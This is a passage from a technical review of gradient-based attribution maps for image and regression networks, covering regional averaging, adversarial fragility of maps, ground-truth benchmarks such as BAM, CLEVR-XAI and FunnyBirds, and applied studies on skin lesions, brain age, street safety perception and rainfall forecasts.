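At $v=0$, the second region has a gradient of zero, so the first ranks higher. Brightening every pixel in the second region by 0.02, about five steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale, raises the score by only 0.02. But the rate at which the score responds to uniform brightening in that region rises from 0 to 2, twice the rate for the first region. Every pixel in the region has the same gradient, so no gradients cancel and the ranking reverses under every pooling rule.

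A weaker guarantee is that averaging over fixed segments never increases the distance between the original picture's map and the altered picture's map. This follows from the inequality that Gong and colleagues proved for two networks, which holds for any two maps. In the example, averaging doesn't reduce the distance either. The guarantee may not hold if a superpixel algorithm is rerun on the altered picture, because it may draw different segments, which an attacker could also exploit.

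Averaging protects better against accidental changes to the image than against deliberate ones. Sensor noise and file compression push the pixels in no particular direction. If the resulting changes in the gradient are independent from pixel to pixel, averaging over a segment of 1,600 pixels shrinks them 40-fold. An attacker, however, can choose changes that don't cancel. To first order, controlling 30 regional scores while keeping the output fixed means solving 31 equations, and the attacker can adjust 150,528 values in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels. The remaining uncertainty is whether the changes that solve the equations are small enough to be invisible.

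For the same reason, a test with random noise gives little information about attacks. To first order, the most effective change to the image moves a regional score about 388 times (the square root of 150,528) as far as a typical random change of the same overall size. Bhusal and colleagues found that adversarial training made maps steadier under Gaussian noise, but their test measured accidental instability.

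Mean absolute gradients can look especially steady because averaging over a segment hides changes in individual gradients. If every gradient in a 1,600-pixel segment were redrawn at random with the same typical size, the segment's score would usually change by only about 3%. Guided maps are steady too. Nie and colleagues imperceptibly altered a photograph of a panda so that VGG-16 classified it as a "busby", a tall fur hat. The plain gradient map changed a great deal, but the guided map hardly changed even though the classification had.

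A direct test would hold the segments fixed, attack the regional ranking by altering the image, and record how large a change it takes to replace the top region. The evaluation of XRAI has no such test, though Kapishnikov and colleagues mention that many maps are fragile under attack. Gong and colleagues tested stability by comparing different networks on the same pictures, not by altering the pictures. Until someone runs the attack, an auditor who receives pictures from a party with an interest in the outcome has no good reason to trust regional averages more than pixel maps.

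The interested party may also have built the network. The added logit function and the tiny waves described earlier change the gradient for every picture without altering the pictures themselves. Sixt and colleagues note that other researchers have hidden a classifier's bias from LIME and SHAP, so switching to a method that doesn't use gradients isn't a complete defence.

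## Tests on images where the right answer is known

None of the tests so far uses images where the right answer is known. When a ranking puts the water spout first for "fireboat", nobody knows independently whether the network relies on the spout. Some researchers therefore build images where they know in advance which regions a well-trained network has to use, and check whether the attributions fall there.

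Whoever builds the data knows which pixels carry information about the label, but not necessarily whether a particular network uses those pixels and only those. Some test designs give much better evidence of which pixels the network uses than others.

### Two networks looking at the same picture

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a benchmark called BAM by cutting objects such as dogs and backpacks out of one photo collection and pasting them at random places into scenes from another. It has 100,000 pictures, 1,000 for each pairing of ten kinds of object with ten kinds of scene. They trained two ResNet50s on the same pictures, one to identify the object and the other to identify the scene.

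Removing the objects cut the first network's accuracy from 91.1% to 9.7%, no better than guessing. The scene network's accuracy rose slightly, from 94.0% to 95.5%. The pasted dog therefore matters far more to the first network than to the scene network, and a good attribution method should reflect that.

To score a region, they keep only the positive values of each attribution map, rescale the map to run from 0 to 1, and average it over the object's pixels. Among the pixel maps, Grad-CAM showed the largest difference between the two networks' averages, and the plain gradient did poorly. Rescaling may partly explain the plain gradient's poor result. If the dog's average gradient is 0.2 in both networks, but the largest gradient in the picture is 0.4 in the first and 1 in the second, the dog scores 0.5 in the first and 0.2 in the second.

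A second test uses only the scene network and checks whether a method gives a region a lower value after a dog is pasted over it. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM did best, and a random choice of pixels would pass about half the time. The test's logic is somewhat weak, though, because the scene network became more confident for most pictures when the object was removed. Its score therefore does depend on the object, as a distraction, and a method that measures sensitivity could correctly give the dog a high value.

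The third test adds a patch that looks like a dog but that an optimiser has adjusted until the network's outputs barely change. In over 80% of pictures, most methods gave the region a much higher attribution once the patch was there, with the plain gradient and Grad-CAM as the exceptions. This is evidence against multiplying by the pixel values, which makes any conspicuous patch stand out. But the test checks whether attributions stay steady more than whether they are correct, because the network's score can stay the same when a region changes and still depend on that region, as with the contrast detector.

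Yang and Kim also pasted dogs into only some of the scene classes. When dogs appeared in just one class, bamboo forest, removing the dog lowered the accuracy for that class from 97% to 78%. When dogs appeared in seven or more of the ten classes, removing them made little difference. Grad-CAM's average over the dog closely followed this decline in the dog's effect. The other pixel maps changed much less, and those from guided backpropagation always showed the dog's outline.

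### The share that falls on the right object

BAM changes which parts of a picture matter by changing the network. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) keeps the network and the picture fixed and changes the question. Its pictures show three to ten computer-drawn shapes on a grey floor, and a network answers questions such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The scalar score is the logit of the network's answer. For 39,761 simple questions, a single object determines the right answer. The network is a small convolutional one with layers that compare pairs of image locations, and it answers 98.2% of these questions correctly.

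The main measure is the share of all attribution that lies inside the right object's outline. It needs one positive number per pixel, so ten ways of combining the colour channels were tried, and the best result was reported for each method. For this measure, the best way was usually to sum the squared channel values. Squaring can change the share a lot. For example, if an object covers 10% of a picture and its pixels have gradients of 3, against 1 elsewhere, it holds 25% of the total before squaring and 50% after.

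The results below cover simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column is the average in the first column divided by the average in the second.

| Method | Share on the right object | Share on any object | Right object's part of the share on objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.85 | 0.96 | 89% |
| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.97 | 73% |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.73 | 82% |
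| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.72 | 81% |
| Plain gradient | 0.49 | 0.66 | 74% |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.56 | 77% |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.32 | 28% |

Integrated gradients put a larger share of their attribution on the right object than the plain gradient does, 0.71 to 0.49, but only because they leave the floor blank. The last column shows that they are no better at picking the right object from among the others. The best baseline was the average colour of the pictures, which is grey like the floor, and pixels that match the baseline get zero attribution, as with the black camera earlier. With a black baseline, the share on the right object fell to 0.27.

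A third of the plain gradient's squared total falls on the empty floor. Arras and colleagues count this as error, since the floor contains no information about the answer. However, the network has to detect objects wherever they appear, so painting something on bare floor could well change its answer. A non-zero gradient there may accurately reflect that sensitivity.

The plain gradient's share is also higher on large objects. It reaches 0.82 on those with an outline of more than 1,000 pixels, slightly above the 0.80 for integrated gradients. An object with a low share can still rank first if regions are ranked by their average. In the example above, the object holds only a quarter of the unsquared total, but its mean is three times that of the background. Arras and colleagues don't report averages per region, so we can't tell from their results how often this happens.

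To check their main assumption, they looked at colour questions alone, because a network might answer a question about shape from a shadow but can learn an object's colour only from the object. The plain gradient's share was again 0.49, and the shares of most other methods barely changed. The methods ranked in much the same order on complicated questions that involve several objects.

### Body parts and the effect of removing them

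An attribution can highlight the right object and still be wrong about which of its parts matter. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) tests this with 50 species of cartoon bird. Each species has its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail, and the researchers can redraw any bird with any of these parts removed.

Half of the training pictures had parts removed at random, and every species that fitted the remaining parts counted as a correct label. A picture of a bird without a beak therefore resembles the training pictures, whereas removal tests on photographs produce unfamiliar pictures.

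The regional score is the sum of the attributions inside a part, after widening the part's outline slightly to include its edges. For each of 500 test birds, Hesse and colleagues rank the five parts by this sum and also by how much the logit falls when the part is removed. If $\rho$ is the average rank correlation between the two, the score is

$$\text{SD}=\frac{1+\rho}{2}$$

so 1 is perfect and 0.5 means no relation. They ran the test on two convolutional networks and a vision transformer.

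| Method | VGG16 | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| Integrated gradients, absolute values | 0.69 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| RISE | 0.73 | 0.56 | 0.79 |

Gradient times input does little better than chance here. With five parts and 500 birds, the score would vary by about 0.01 by chance, so the transformer's 0.51 is indistinguishable from a random order. The other two values are probably above chance, but they correspond to rank correlations of only 0.10 and 0.08. Integrated gradients are clearly better, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.34, though these are still weak for judging whether the beak mattered more than the tail.

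The methods did much better at a coarser task. Hesse and colleagues chose two species that each shared a different pair of parts with the bird in the picture, and checked whether each species' explanation favoured its own pair. Guessing would score 0.5. Signed sums of integrated gradients scored 0.92, 0.98 and 0.91 on the three networks, and sums of absolute values scored 0.84, 0.86 and 0.74. The signs help to show which parts count against a species, and this result is the most direct experimental support for keeping them when summing integrated gradients over regions.

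The plain gradient wasn't among the methods tested, so the results aren't direct evidence about its average over a beak. The answer key is also weak because it is computed by removing one part at a time, which Hesse and colleagues acknowledge treats the network as if it processed each part separately. Their 50 species are a small sample of 2,592 possible combinations, so two or three parts will often be enough to identify a bird. The network can then use one part when another is removed, as with the fireboat's hull and spout, and each part gets a low "true" importance. Some of the poor correlations may reflect this rather than a failure of the methods.

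In *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth*, Singh, Barsky and colleagues (2026) criticize deletion scores for the same reason. If several regions of a picture would each justify the answer, a map that correctly marks one of them scores badly because the others remain after that one is deleted.

### Labels that only one region can explain

A test can avoid redundancy by making everything else in the picture useless for predicting the label. In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?*, Zhou, Booth and colleagues (2021) took photographs of two similar bird species and reassigned the labels by coin toss, so that the birds themselves no longer helped. Then they altered part of every picture with a positive label, for example by adding a watermark, blurring a patch or shifting its brightness. A network that gets 95% of new pictures right must be using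 the alteration.

They trained 100 ResNet-34 networks this way, and 70 passed 95%. For these 70, they measured the share of absolute attribution inside the altered area. They thought this share should be near 100%, but no method achieved that consistently. SHAP did best, averaging 69% in areas that covered an average of 40% of the picture. The methods found a watermark more easily when it was present than when it was missing, although its absence is what indicates a negative label.

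Again, a regional average would give a more favorable result than the share. Taking those two averages at face value, the mean attribution inside the altered area is about 3.3 times the mean outside. The area would therefore usually rank first of two regions, but it might not rank first of thirty, because a few small segments elsewhere could have higher means.

Zhou and colleagues also varied how often the labels were reassigned. If an image keeps its original label with probability $r$, a network can use the bird as well as the alteration. In a perfect network, the alteration should get at least $1.5-r$ of the credit by Shapley values, which is 80% when $r=0.7$. For watermarks, the credit given by the plain gradient roughly stayed within the allowed range as $r$ changed, but only on pictures that had the watermark. For the other alterations, no method showed a clear trend.

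This design gives the strongest guarantee of any here that the network uses the planted region, but the network may also use other regions. For example, if the alteration brightens a patch and the photographs vary in overall exposure, the best way to detect it is to compare the patch with its surroundings. The surroundings should then get some attribution, as the white card beside the mole should, so expecting 100% of the attribution to fall inside the patch is too strict.

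Zhou and colleagues criticise BAM because it doesn't guarantee that a network uses the pasted object. Pasting dogs into one class of scene lets a network use the dog to recognise that class, but the network could still classify every image by its background. This is a fair criticism, though the fall from 97% to 78% when the dog was removed shows that Yang and Kim's network did use it.

### Gradients where the information could have been

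Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, built a test from images with two blocks, one above the other. One block contains a handwritten digit that determines the class, and the other contains a pattern that is the same for both classes. The digit is on top in some images and at the bottom in others.

The gradients of ordinarily trained networks highlighted both blocks, while those of adversarially trained networks highlighted mostly the digit. When the digit was always in the top block, the ordinary networks' gradients also highlighted mostly the digit, so the problem seems to come from the digit's changing position. Shah and colleagues call this problem feature leakage and prove that it occurs for a simple network with one hidden layer on a simplified version of the data.

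A case with two numbers shows how it happens. Let the digit be +1 or −1, placed in either $x_1$ or $x_2$, with 0 in the other position. The score

$$f(x)=x_1+x_2$$

classifies every picture correctly, and its gradient is (1, 1) every time. The average gradient of the empty region equals that of the region with the digit, for every pooling rule. As a statement about the network this is right, since writing a digit in the empty region would change the score. It is no help to someone who wants to know which region produced the present score. Gradient times input gets this right, but only because the empty region happens to have the value zero.

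Adversarial training discourages this solution. An attacker who can shift each number by 0.2 can lower the linear score from 1 to 0.6 by changing both positions. If a network instead ignores values between −0.2 and 0.2, and its score rises a little faster outside that range, the same attack lowers the score only to 0.75. This network's gradient in the empty region is zero because it ignores small changes there.

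Shah and colleagues saw a similar contrast on ordinary image sets. They retrained networks on images that kept only the pixels with the largest gradients, or only those with the smallest. If large gradients mark informative pixels, the networks trained on the first set should do better. This was often not the case when the gradients came from ordinary networks, but it was when they came from adversarially trained ones. Averaging over regions doesn't prevent leakage, because an empty region can have the same gradient as a full one. The floor in CLEVR-XAI may well be another example of this.

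### Regions that help without being informative

In all of these designs, the researchers treat a region as unimportant if it carries no information about the label. In *Scrutinizing XAI Using Linear Ground-Truth Data with Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2022) formalize this by requiring that an important feature be statistically associated with the label. Their images are 8 by 8 pixels and contain a signal pattern, a distracting pattern that partly overlaps it, and noise. The data are linear, so the researchers can work out exactly which pixels are associated with the label.

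Most of the methods they tested couldn't separate the informative pixels from suppressors like the white card beside the mole.

Would averaging over a region help? Take three patches of equal size. Patch A contains signal plus distraction, B contains only distraction, C contains only signal, and every pixel has a little independent noise. The network can estimate the signal from C, or from A minus B. The second estimate has twice the noise variance, so the best combination gives it half the weight:

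$$\hat s=\tfrac23\,\bar x_C+\tfrac13\,(\bar x_A-\bar x_B)$$

where each $\bar x$ is the average brightness of a patch. (This holds as long as the noise is small compared with the distraction.) The summed gradients are therefore 2/3 for C, 1/3 for A and −1/3 for B. All the pixels in B have the same sign, so nothing cancels, and with absolute values B ties with A. Averaging removes static but leaves a suppressor that fills a whole region exactly where it was.

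By the standard of Wilming and colleagues, B is a false positive, even though the network uses it. The benchmark therefore tests whether an attribution can be read as a statement about the data, and it penalises a method for showing that the network uses B. *XAI-TRIS* (2023), from the same group, extended the tests to non-linear problems and found that popular methods often did no better than random maps or edge detectors by this standard.

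### Grouping before explaining, or afterwards

Maps of temperature or humidity are an extreme case of correlated pixels, because neighbouring grid cells hold nearly the same values. Krell, Kamangir and colleagues (2023), in *Aggregation Strategies to Improve XAI for Geoscience Models that Use Correlated, High-Dimensional Rasters*, studied a network that forecasts coastal fog. They compared explanations of grouped inputs with explanations of smaller units, which they then summed into groups. The explanations depended heavily on the grouping, and relying on a single scheme was misleading. The researchers suggest using several schemes and checking where the explanations differ, because a pattern that appears only with large groups is probably one the network uses at that scale.

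The correct attributions for the fog network are unknown. A later study by Krell and other colleagues, *The Influence of Correlated Features on Neural Network Attribution Methods in Geoscience*, uses artificial data whose target is a sum of separate functions, one for each grid cell, so the correct contribution of every cell is known. As they made the cells more correlated, attributions varied much more between networks trained on the same data. Explaining superpixels instead of single cells reduced that variation substantially.

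Depending on the method, grouping pixels into regions first can give a different result from grouping them last. For example, suppose the score is $x_1x_2x_3$, all three pixels equal 1, the baseline is black, and the first two pixels form one region.

| Method | Explain pixels, then add up | Explain the two regions directly |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 2, 1 | 2, 1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 1/3 |
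| Shapley values | 2/3, 1/3 | 1/2, 1/2 |

Gradients add up, so grouping pixels into regions before or after computing them gives the same result, but the order matters for Shapley values. Computing Shapley values for whole regions treats each region as either present or absent. Blacking out either region takes the score from 1 to 0, so splitting the credit evenly between them is reasonable. Methods that switch whole regions on and off can therefore benefit from grouping first. Averaging gradients over a region gives steadier numbers but no new information about how its pixels act together.

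The right answers in the artificial data also come from the target function, so a faithful attribution can disagree with them when the network splits the weight between near-identical cells differently than the function does. As with the identical pixels earlier, summing signed values over a region that contains all of those cells removes the disagreement. This is the best argument for regional scores from any of these designs.

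### Benchmarks from 2026

The two broadest comparisons from 2026 return to real images and documents, without a planted answer. In *Toward Faithful Segmentation Attribution via Benchmarking and Dual-Evidence Fusion*, Sakib, Aranya and colleagues (2026) study networks that label every pixel of a photograph. Their score is the average probability of a class, such as "dog", over the dog's pixels. They replace the top 20% of pixels inside the dog with the mean colour and record how far the score falls, then do the same outside the dog.

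Maps made by masking squares of the picture one at a time caused the largest drops in the score inside the object. Gradient maps were much faster to compute and changed less when the researchers added noise or blur to the picture. A mixture of the two beat the steadiest gradient map on the deletion test in all 17 runs. Masking has the same built-in advantage in this test as LIME had in the earlier removal tests. The gradients were taken at a late layer of the network instead of at the pixels, and all three networks were convolutional. These results are therefore only indirect evidence about averaged input gradients.

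Saifullah and colleagues cover the transformers that Sakib and colleagues leave out. They tested 13 methods on four models that read scanned documents, using eight datasets and 17 measures of quality. After they pooled every map into words and image patches, occlusion was the most faithful method overall. Several measures of faithfulness agreed moderately or strongly with one another, but two of the 17 measures gave unreliable results.

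Among the known-answer tests described here, only FunnyBirds includes a vision transformer. Its results for gradients are no better on the transformer than on the older networks.

### Is attribution inside the object a sign of faithfulness?

Integrated gradients beat gradient times input in both CLEVR-XAI and FunnyBirds, and no method comes close to a perfect score on the stricter tests. Otherwise, the benchmarks' results differ widely. Grad-CAM is among the best methods in BAM and the worst in CLEVR-XAI, and in FunnyBirds it ranges from good to poor depending on the network. Object size partly explains these differences. BAM's objects are between a third and a half as large as the scene, which suits Grad-CAM's coarse map, while many of the shapes in CLEVR-XAI are tiny. On the larger CLEVR-XAI shapes, Grad-CAM's share rises from 0.09 to 0.29.

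Guided backpropagation fails the randomisation tests and barely reacts in BAM, yet it does well in CLEVR-XAI, where 81% of the attribution it places on objects falls on the right one. Arras and colleagues take this as a reason to distrust the randomisation tests, but the results may also be compatible. Asking an ordinary classifier about a different class changes only the signal that starts the backward pass, whereas a different question in CLEVR-XAI changes the network's input and therefore which ReLUs switch on. Guided backpropagation depends on which ReLUs are on. If this difference explains the results, its success in CLEVR-XAI won't carry over to comparing "fireboat" with "ferry" in a single photograph.

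A high share inside the object's outline is good evidence only if a map that ignored the network would have scored badly. The removal tests showed that photographs with one main object don't meet this condition, so there the share measures only agreement with what a person would point to. CLEVR-XAI meets it much better. A map that marked all the shapes equally, whatever the question, would put at most a third of its object share on the right one. The plain gradient puts 74% there, which is good evidence that it depends on the question.

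A map that only finds objects is also unlikely to pass comparisons between networks, such as those in BAM. But Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for complete and linear methods such as integrated gradients, two networks can have different attributions for a feature and still respond identically when that feature changes near the actual image. A difference in attribution therefore needs to be checked by removing the feature, as Yang and Kim did.

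None of these benchmarks tests the signed mean of the plain gradient over superpixels, so its users have no published score to rely on. Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before explaining the real network, users train one that must use a known feature and check whether the planned method finds it. For regional averages, this test should use the same segmentation, colour step and pooling rule as the real analysis, and the analyst should record how often the region containing the known feature ranks first among segments of similar size.

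## Regional averages in applied studies of real scores

Doctors often mark skin biopsy sites with ink, and the ink appears in photographs used to train diagnostic networks. *Global Saliency* (Pfau, Young and colleagues, 2019) averaged attributions over the inked pixels to test whether such a network had learned to respond to the ink. Nobody knew the right answer in advance, so the value of a study like this depends on what else the researchers checked.

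### Ink, rocks and watermarks

Pfau and colleagues used 12,563 photographs and a DenseNet-121, a convolutional network that chose among seven labels. A second network outlined the ink. They averaged the attributions over the ink in each photograph, then combined these averages for each diagnosis. The attributions came from Grad-CAM and from a variant of gradient times input in which the classes compete for each pixel, so they did not average plain gradients in either case.

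Ink appeared in 58% of the melanoma photographs and in 76% of those of actinic keratosis, a scaly patch caused by sun damage. Pfau and colleagues trained a second network on photographs selected so that 66% of those for each diagnosis contained ink. If the first network had linked ink to particular diagnoses, its averages should vary more between diagnoses than the second network's. Their variance was higher, at 0.007 against 0.003, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (P = 0.33). The result also depended on the pooling rule. When Pfau and colleagues replaced the mean with the share of the top 2% of pixels that lay on ink, Grad-CAM still distinguished the two networks, but the other method didn't.

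Melanoma consistently had more attribution on ink than most other classes. This is odd because ink was rarer in melanoma photographs than in four of the six other classes, so a network relying only on frequency would treat ink as evidence against melanoma. Pfau and colleagues suggest that ink looks like dark skin pigment, but leave this for future experiments to confirm.

Their most convincing result doesn't use attributions. They replaced everything except the ink with the photograph's average colour, which removed the lesion. The first network kept its diagnosis for 52% of the photographs. The network trained on balanced ink switched to "other" for 79% of the photographs, which is a more sensible response to a picture without a lesion.

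Hinns and Martens extended this approach in June 2025 from one region to every named region in a picture. They object that an average of, say, 15 on the ink means little without other averages to compare it with. Their Segment Attribution Tables list segments such as "eyes" or "mane", which a segmentation model finds from a text prompt. With $m_p$ for the attribution at pixel $p$ and $|A_k|$ for the number of pixels in segment $k$, as before, they rank segments by

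$$|R_k|=\left|\frac{1}{|A_k|}\sum_{p\in A_k}m_p\right|$$

The absolute value comes after the averaging, as described earlier, and in the ImageNet experiment $A_k$ includes the two pixels of padding.

To summarise many pictures, they average these numbers by segment name in two ways. One average covers only the pictures that contain the segment, and the other counts a missing segment as zero. Suppose a watermark appears in 15 of 100 pictures, and its mean across those 15 is 0.02. The first average is 0.02 and the second is 0.003, so the second can be close to zero for a rare shortcut.

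Hinns and Martens used different attribution methods in different experiments. For VGG16 on ImageNet they used Deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of layer-wise relevance propagation, and the eyes ranked first for "Chihuahua". They don't name the method for their experiment on biased actions. In those training pictures people climb on rock walls, dive underwater and fish at the water's surface, so a network can recognise the action from the setting. They trained one network on these pictures and another on a mixture with more varied settings, which they also randomly cropped and flipped. They show six rankings, one for each of three actions and two networks, and the person ranks first in only one. The second network gave the person more weight for all three actions, and rock and water generally got less. This change is plausible, but the networks differ in both the pictures and the cropping,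 so the varied settings may not explain all of it.

The watermark experiment is stronger. Hinns and Martens placed watermarks in random corners of zebra photographs and trained networks to tell zebras from horses. They computed attributions with LRP-Z, a basic form of layer-wise relevance propagation. Sarpong and Commey list a closely related form as equivalent to gradient times input in ReLU networks without bias terms, so the method here is closer to gradients than Deep Taylor decomposition is. The watermark had a mean attribution of 0.0135, compared with 0.0051 for the mane and 0.0013 for the hooves. Small segments tend to have higher means, so these figures don't show that the watermark's total contribution to the score was larger than the mane's.

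The better evidence comes from retraining the network with different shares of watermarked zebras and testing every version on the same pictures. Because the watermark is the same in every test, a rise in its rank must come from the weights. The watermark ranked high once about 15% of the training zebras had one. At 25%, adding watermarks to the test pictures still changed accuracy by only 3.6%, and with more watermarks in training the change grew to 50%. Hinns and Martens conclude that the shortcut shows up in the table before it shows up in accuracy. That may well be right, since a watermark can raise the zebra logit without changing the predicted class. Recording how far the logit fell when the watermark was removed would have settled the question.

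### Predicting age from brain scans

In brain-age research, a network predicts a person's age from an MRI scan. Researchers lay an anatomical atlas over the scan and combine the attributions of the voxels (three-dimensional pixels) in each named region.

Applied studies summarize attributions by region in very different ways. *Neuroanatomical and clinical factors predicting future cognitive impairment* divides each voxel's attribution by the total for the brain before averaging. *Human-to-monkey transfer learning identifies the frontal white matter as a key determinant* averages integrated gradients over lobes and tissue types. *Analysis and visualization of the effect of multiple sclerosis* starts from SmoothGrad maps, discards the lowest 5% of values, and scores each region by the percentage of its voxels that remain. *Investigation of genetic variants and causal biomarkers associated with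 brain aging* averages absolute integrated gradients over the 100 people with the youngest predicted ages, then looks up the strongest voxels in an atlas. A region with weak attributions everywhere would score high on the percentage of remaining voxels but low on the mean, so "the most important region" means different things across these papers.

Studies often check whether the map agrees with what is already known about ageing. *The role of cortical structural variance in deep learning-based prediction*, a study of unborn babies, visually compared the map with areas that a separate regression analysis had linked to brain age.

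*Anatomic Interpretability in Neuroimage Deep Learning* shows how such a check can mislead. It compares seven kinds of map for a network with an average error of 3.3 years on 1,339 people. Integrated gradients and gradient times input highlighted the brain's surface, the area around the hippocampus, and the ventricles (fluid-filled cavities that widen with age). The plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only areas outside the brain.

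The first two methods may match anatomy partly because of how the scans were prepared. Brain-age researchers often remove the skull from the scan and set everything outside the brain to zero. If that happened here, gradient times input and integrated gradients from a black baseline are both zero at every voxel outside the brain, whatever the network does. The plain gradient could be accurate as well. A network that has only seen zeros outside the brain has not been trained to ignore other values there, so a bright voxel in that area might change the predicted age a lot. Averaging plain gradients over an atlas would hide this effect, because the atlas covers only the brain.

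A more general problem with checking maps against anatomy is that ageing changes many parts of the brain together. One network could predict age from the ventricles and another from the cortex, and a map showing both regions would match known anatomy but be wrong for either network. High attribution isn't good evidence about biology for the same reason, since a network may ignore a structure that ages strongly if a neighbouring one provides the same information. *Neuroanatomical and clinical factors predicting future cognitive impairment* nevertheless suggests that structures with high attribution can be considered more involved in ageing.

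*Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) offers a better test because it uses prediction tasks in which the relevant anatomy is known, ranging from measurements of single structures to scattered lesions. Layer-wise relevance propagation and Grad-CAM failed to locate that anatomy, while SmoothGrad succeeded. The relevant anatomy for brain age is not known, so there the paper relies on overlap with patterns of ageing from the literature. SmoothGrad's success on the other tasks is a decent reason to try it for brain age, though the network may behave differently when many regions can provide the same information.

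Other researchers compare attribution methods with each other. In *Brain Structural Saliency Over The Ages*, Taylor, Shock and colleagues (2022) trained a network on scans from 524 people and tracked each region's attribution over the lifespan. They used both layer-wise relevance propagation and DeepLIFT, which measures changes from a reference input. Attribution rose with age in part of the right temporal lobe and fell in the right fourth ventricle. Agreement between these two methods is weaker support than it seems. According to Sarpong and Commey, one form of layer-wise relevance propagation can reduce to gradient times input, and one form of DeepLIFT approaches integrated gradients for small changes. Both methods therefore tend to share a bias towards voxels far from the reference value.

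### Street safety and where people look

Street-perception models score photographs for how safe, wealthy or boring a place looks. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding human safety perception with eye-tracking systems, street view images*, compared attribution maps for such a model with people's eye movements. They showed each of 127 passers-by in Helsingborg, Sweden, ten pairs of photographs from a set of 300 and asked which place looked safer, while an eye tracker recorded where the person looked. The model had learned to score safety from 1 to 9 using the choices of more than 2,000 people in Stockholm.

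All seven attribution methods are Grad-CAM or relatives of it, which build their maps from a convolutional layer's feature maps, not from input gradients. Kang and colleagues still averaged over regions. They divided each picture using a segmentation model that recognises 150 kinds of object, then averaged each map's values over each object.

XGradCAM came closest to the gaze maps in a direct comparison (a difference of 0.329, against 0.436 for Grad-CAM). EigenCAM was closest on a measure of visual similarity (0.548, against 0.590). Kang and colleagues conclude that these two methods may be more trustworthy if gaze is the benchmark.

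EigenCAM's good result is a reason to doubt that benchmark. The method finds the main pattern in the layer's activations and doesn't use the safety score. If the same activations fed a second output for beauty, the map for beauty would be identical. A map can therefore match human gaze well without containing information about how the network computes a safety score from those activations.

Kang and colleagues also compared the averages per object by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers have the same proportions. The seven methods scored between 0.010 and 0.016. These values are strangely low for averages that are never negative. Two unrelated lists of random numbers between 0 and 150 for the same objects would score about 0.75. Until someone explains the difference, the ranking of the methods on this measure deserves little weight.

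Gaze isn't a complete record of what people used, either, since a viewer can notice a dark sky without looking straight at it. This weakens Kang and colleagues' suggestion that the sky may not be central to perceived safety, which they based on finding that people paid little attention to it. The problem is clearer in *Modeling Subjective Urban Perception with Human Gaze* (2026), which has 10,223 gaze recordings from 96 people looking at 2,248 street pictures. They looked at each picture for seven seconds, then rated how wealthy, safe and boring the place seemed. Each recording therefore goes with three ratings and can't show which features mattered for which.

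Even a perfect record of what people used wouldn't show what the network uses, because a network can reproduce human ratings in a different way. Tan and Deng (2026), in *Vision Models Predict Urban Scene Appraisal with Limited Neural Alignment*, used brain recordings from 63 adults who viewed and rated street scenes in Berlin. They checked whether scenes that produced similar brain responses also produced similar responses in vision models. The models predicted the ratings with correlations of up to 0.87, but none matched the brain responses more than about half as well as the noise in the recordings allowed. One of the models that best predicted the ratings was among the worst at matching the brain responses. If a safety network relies on the paving while people look at the shop signs, a faithful map should differ from where they look.

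### Explaining a forecast of rain over Paris

A weather network outputs a map, so researchers have to reduce it to a single score before computing a gradient. Essafouri, Raynaud and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation of Dynamic Physical Field Predictions using WassersteinGrad*, averaged the predicted rainfall over a box around Paris. They differentiated this average with respect to the high-altitude west–east wind at each point of a grid covering France, with points about 2.5 km apart. Because they averaged the output rather than the gradients, the gradient map still has one value per grid point.

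They added random noise to the wind data. Noise that worsened the forecast by less than 1% moved the gradient map's centre of mass by an average of 10 to 15 km. For a forecast five hours ahead, which requires running the network five times in a row, the shift reached about 115 km.

The effect of such a shift on regional averages depends on the size of the regions. A shift of 15 km, or six grid points, would hardly change the ranking of regions 200 km across, but it could move most of the attribution out of a region 10 km across. A shift of 115 km could change the ranking of large regions too.

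SmoothGrad averages the noisy maps point by point, which blurs a feature that moves from map to map. Essafouri and colleagues instead look for the map that can be turned into each of the noisy maps with the least total movement of attribution. This requires positive values that add up to 1, so they discard the signs by taking absolute values, then divide by the total. Their maps were much steadier than SmoothGrad's. On the ROAD removal test for five-hour forecasts, the new method scored 0.762 and SmoothGrad 0.757, with standard errors of about 0.017, so there is no clear gain in faithfulness.

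The network's 21 input fields also make it harder to get one number per region. The gradient for wind is in millimetres of rain per metre per second, while the gradient for temperature is in millimetres per degree. Adding them makes sense only after choosing a scale for each field, such as its typical day-to-day variation, and the choice of scale can change the ranking of regions.

### When the score is an amount

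Age, rainfall and perceived safety are regression outputs, so there is no $p(1-p)$ factor to shrink the gradients of confident predictions. There is also no competing class, so an analyst can't run the simple check of ranking the regions again for a class that isn't in the picture. If a street model has several outputs, the analyst can instead compare the rankings for "safe" and "boring". For a brain-age network, the analyst could train a second network to predict something else from the same scans and compare the two rankings.

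The gradient's sign matters more for a real score than for a class. A region that makes someone look younger is as interesting as one that makes them look older, but the mean absolute gradient doesn't distinguish the two, and Grad-CAM discards negative values. *Estimating brain age based on a healthy population with deep learning* (2019) adapts Grad-CAM to ages by highlighting small gradients instead of large ones, but a region the network doesn't use also has a small gradient.

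The sign of a plain gradient still shows whether brightening the image would raise or lower the score, not whether a feature is present. Ventricles are dark on the usual scans, so darkening the tissue beside them makes them look larger and may raise the predicted age. A negative average gradient in that tissue would then suggest that the network associates large ventricles with greater age.

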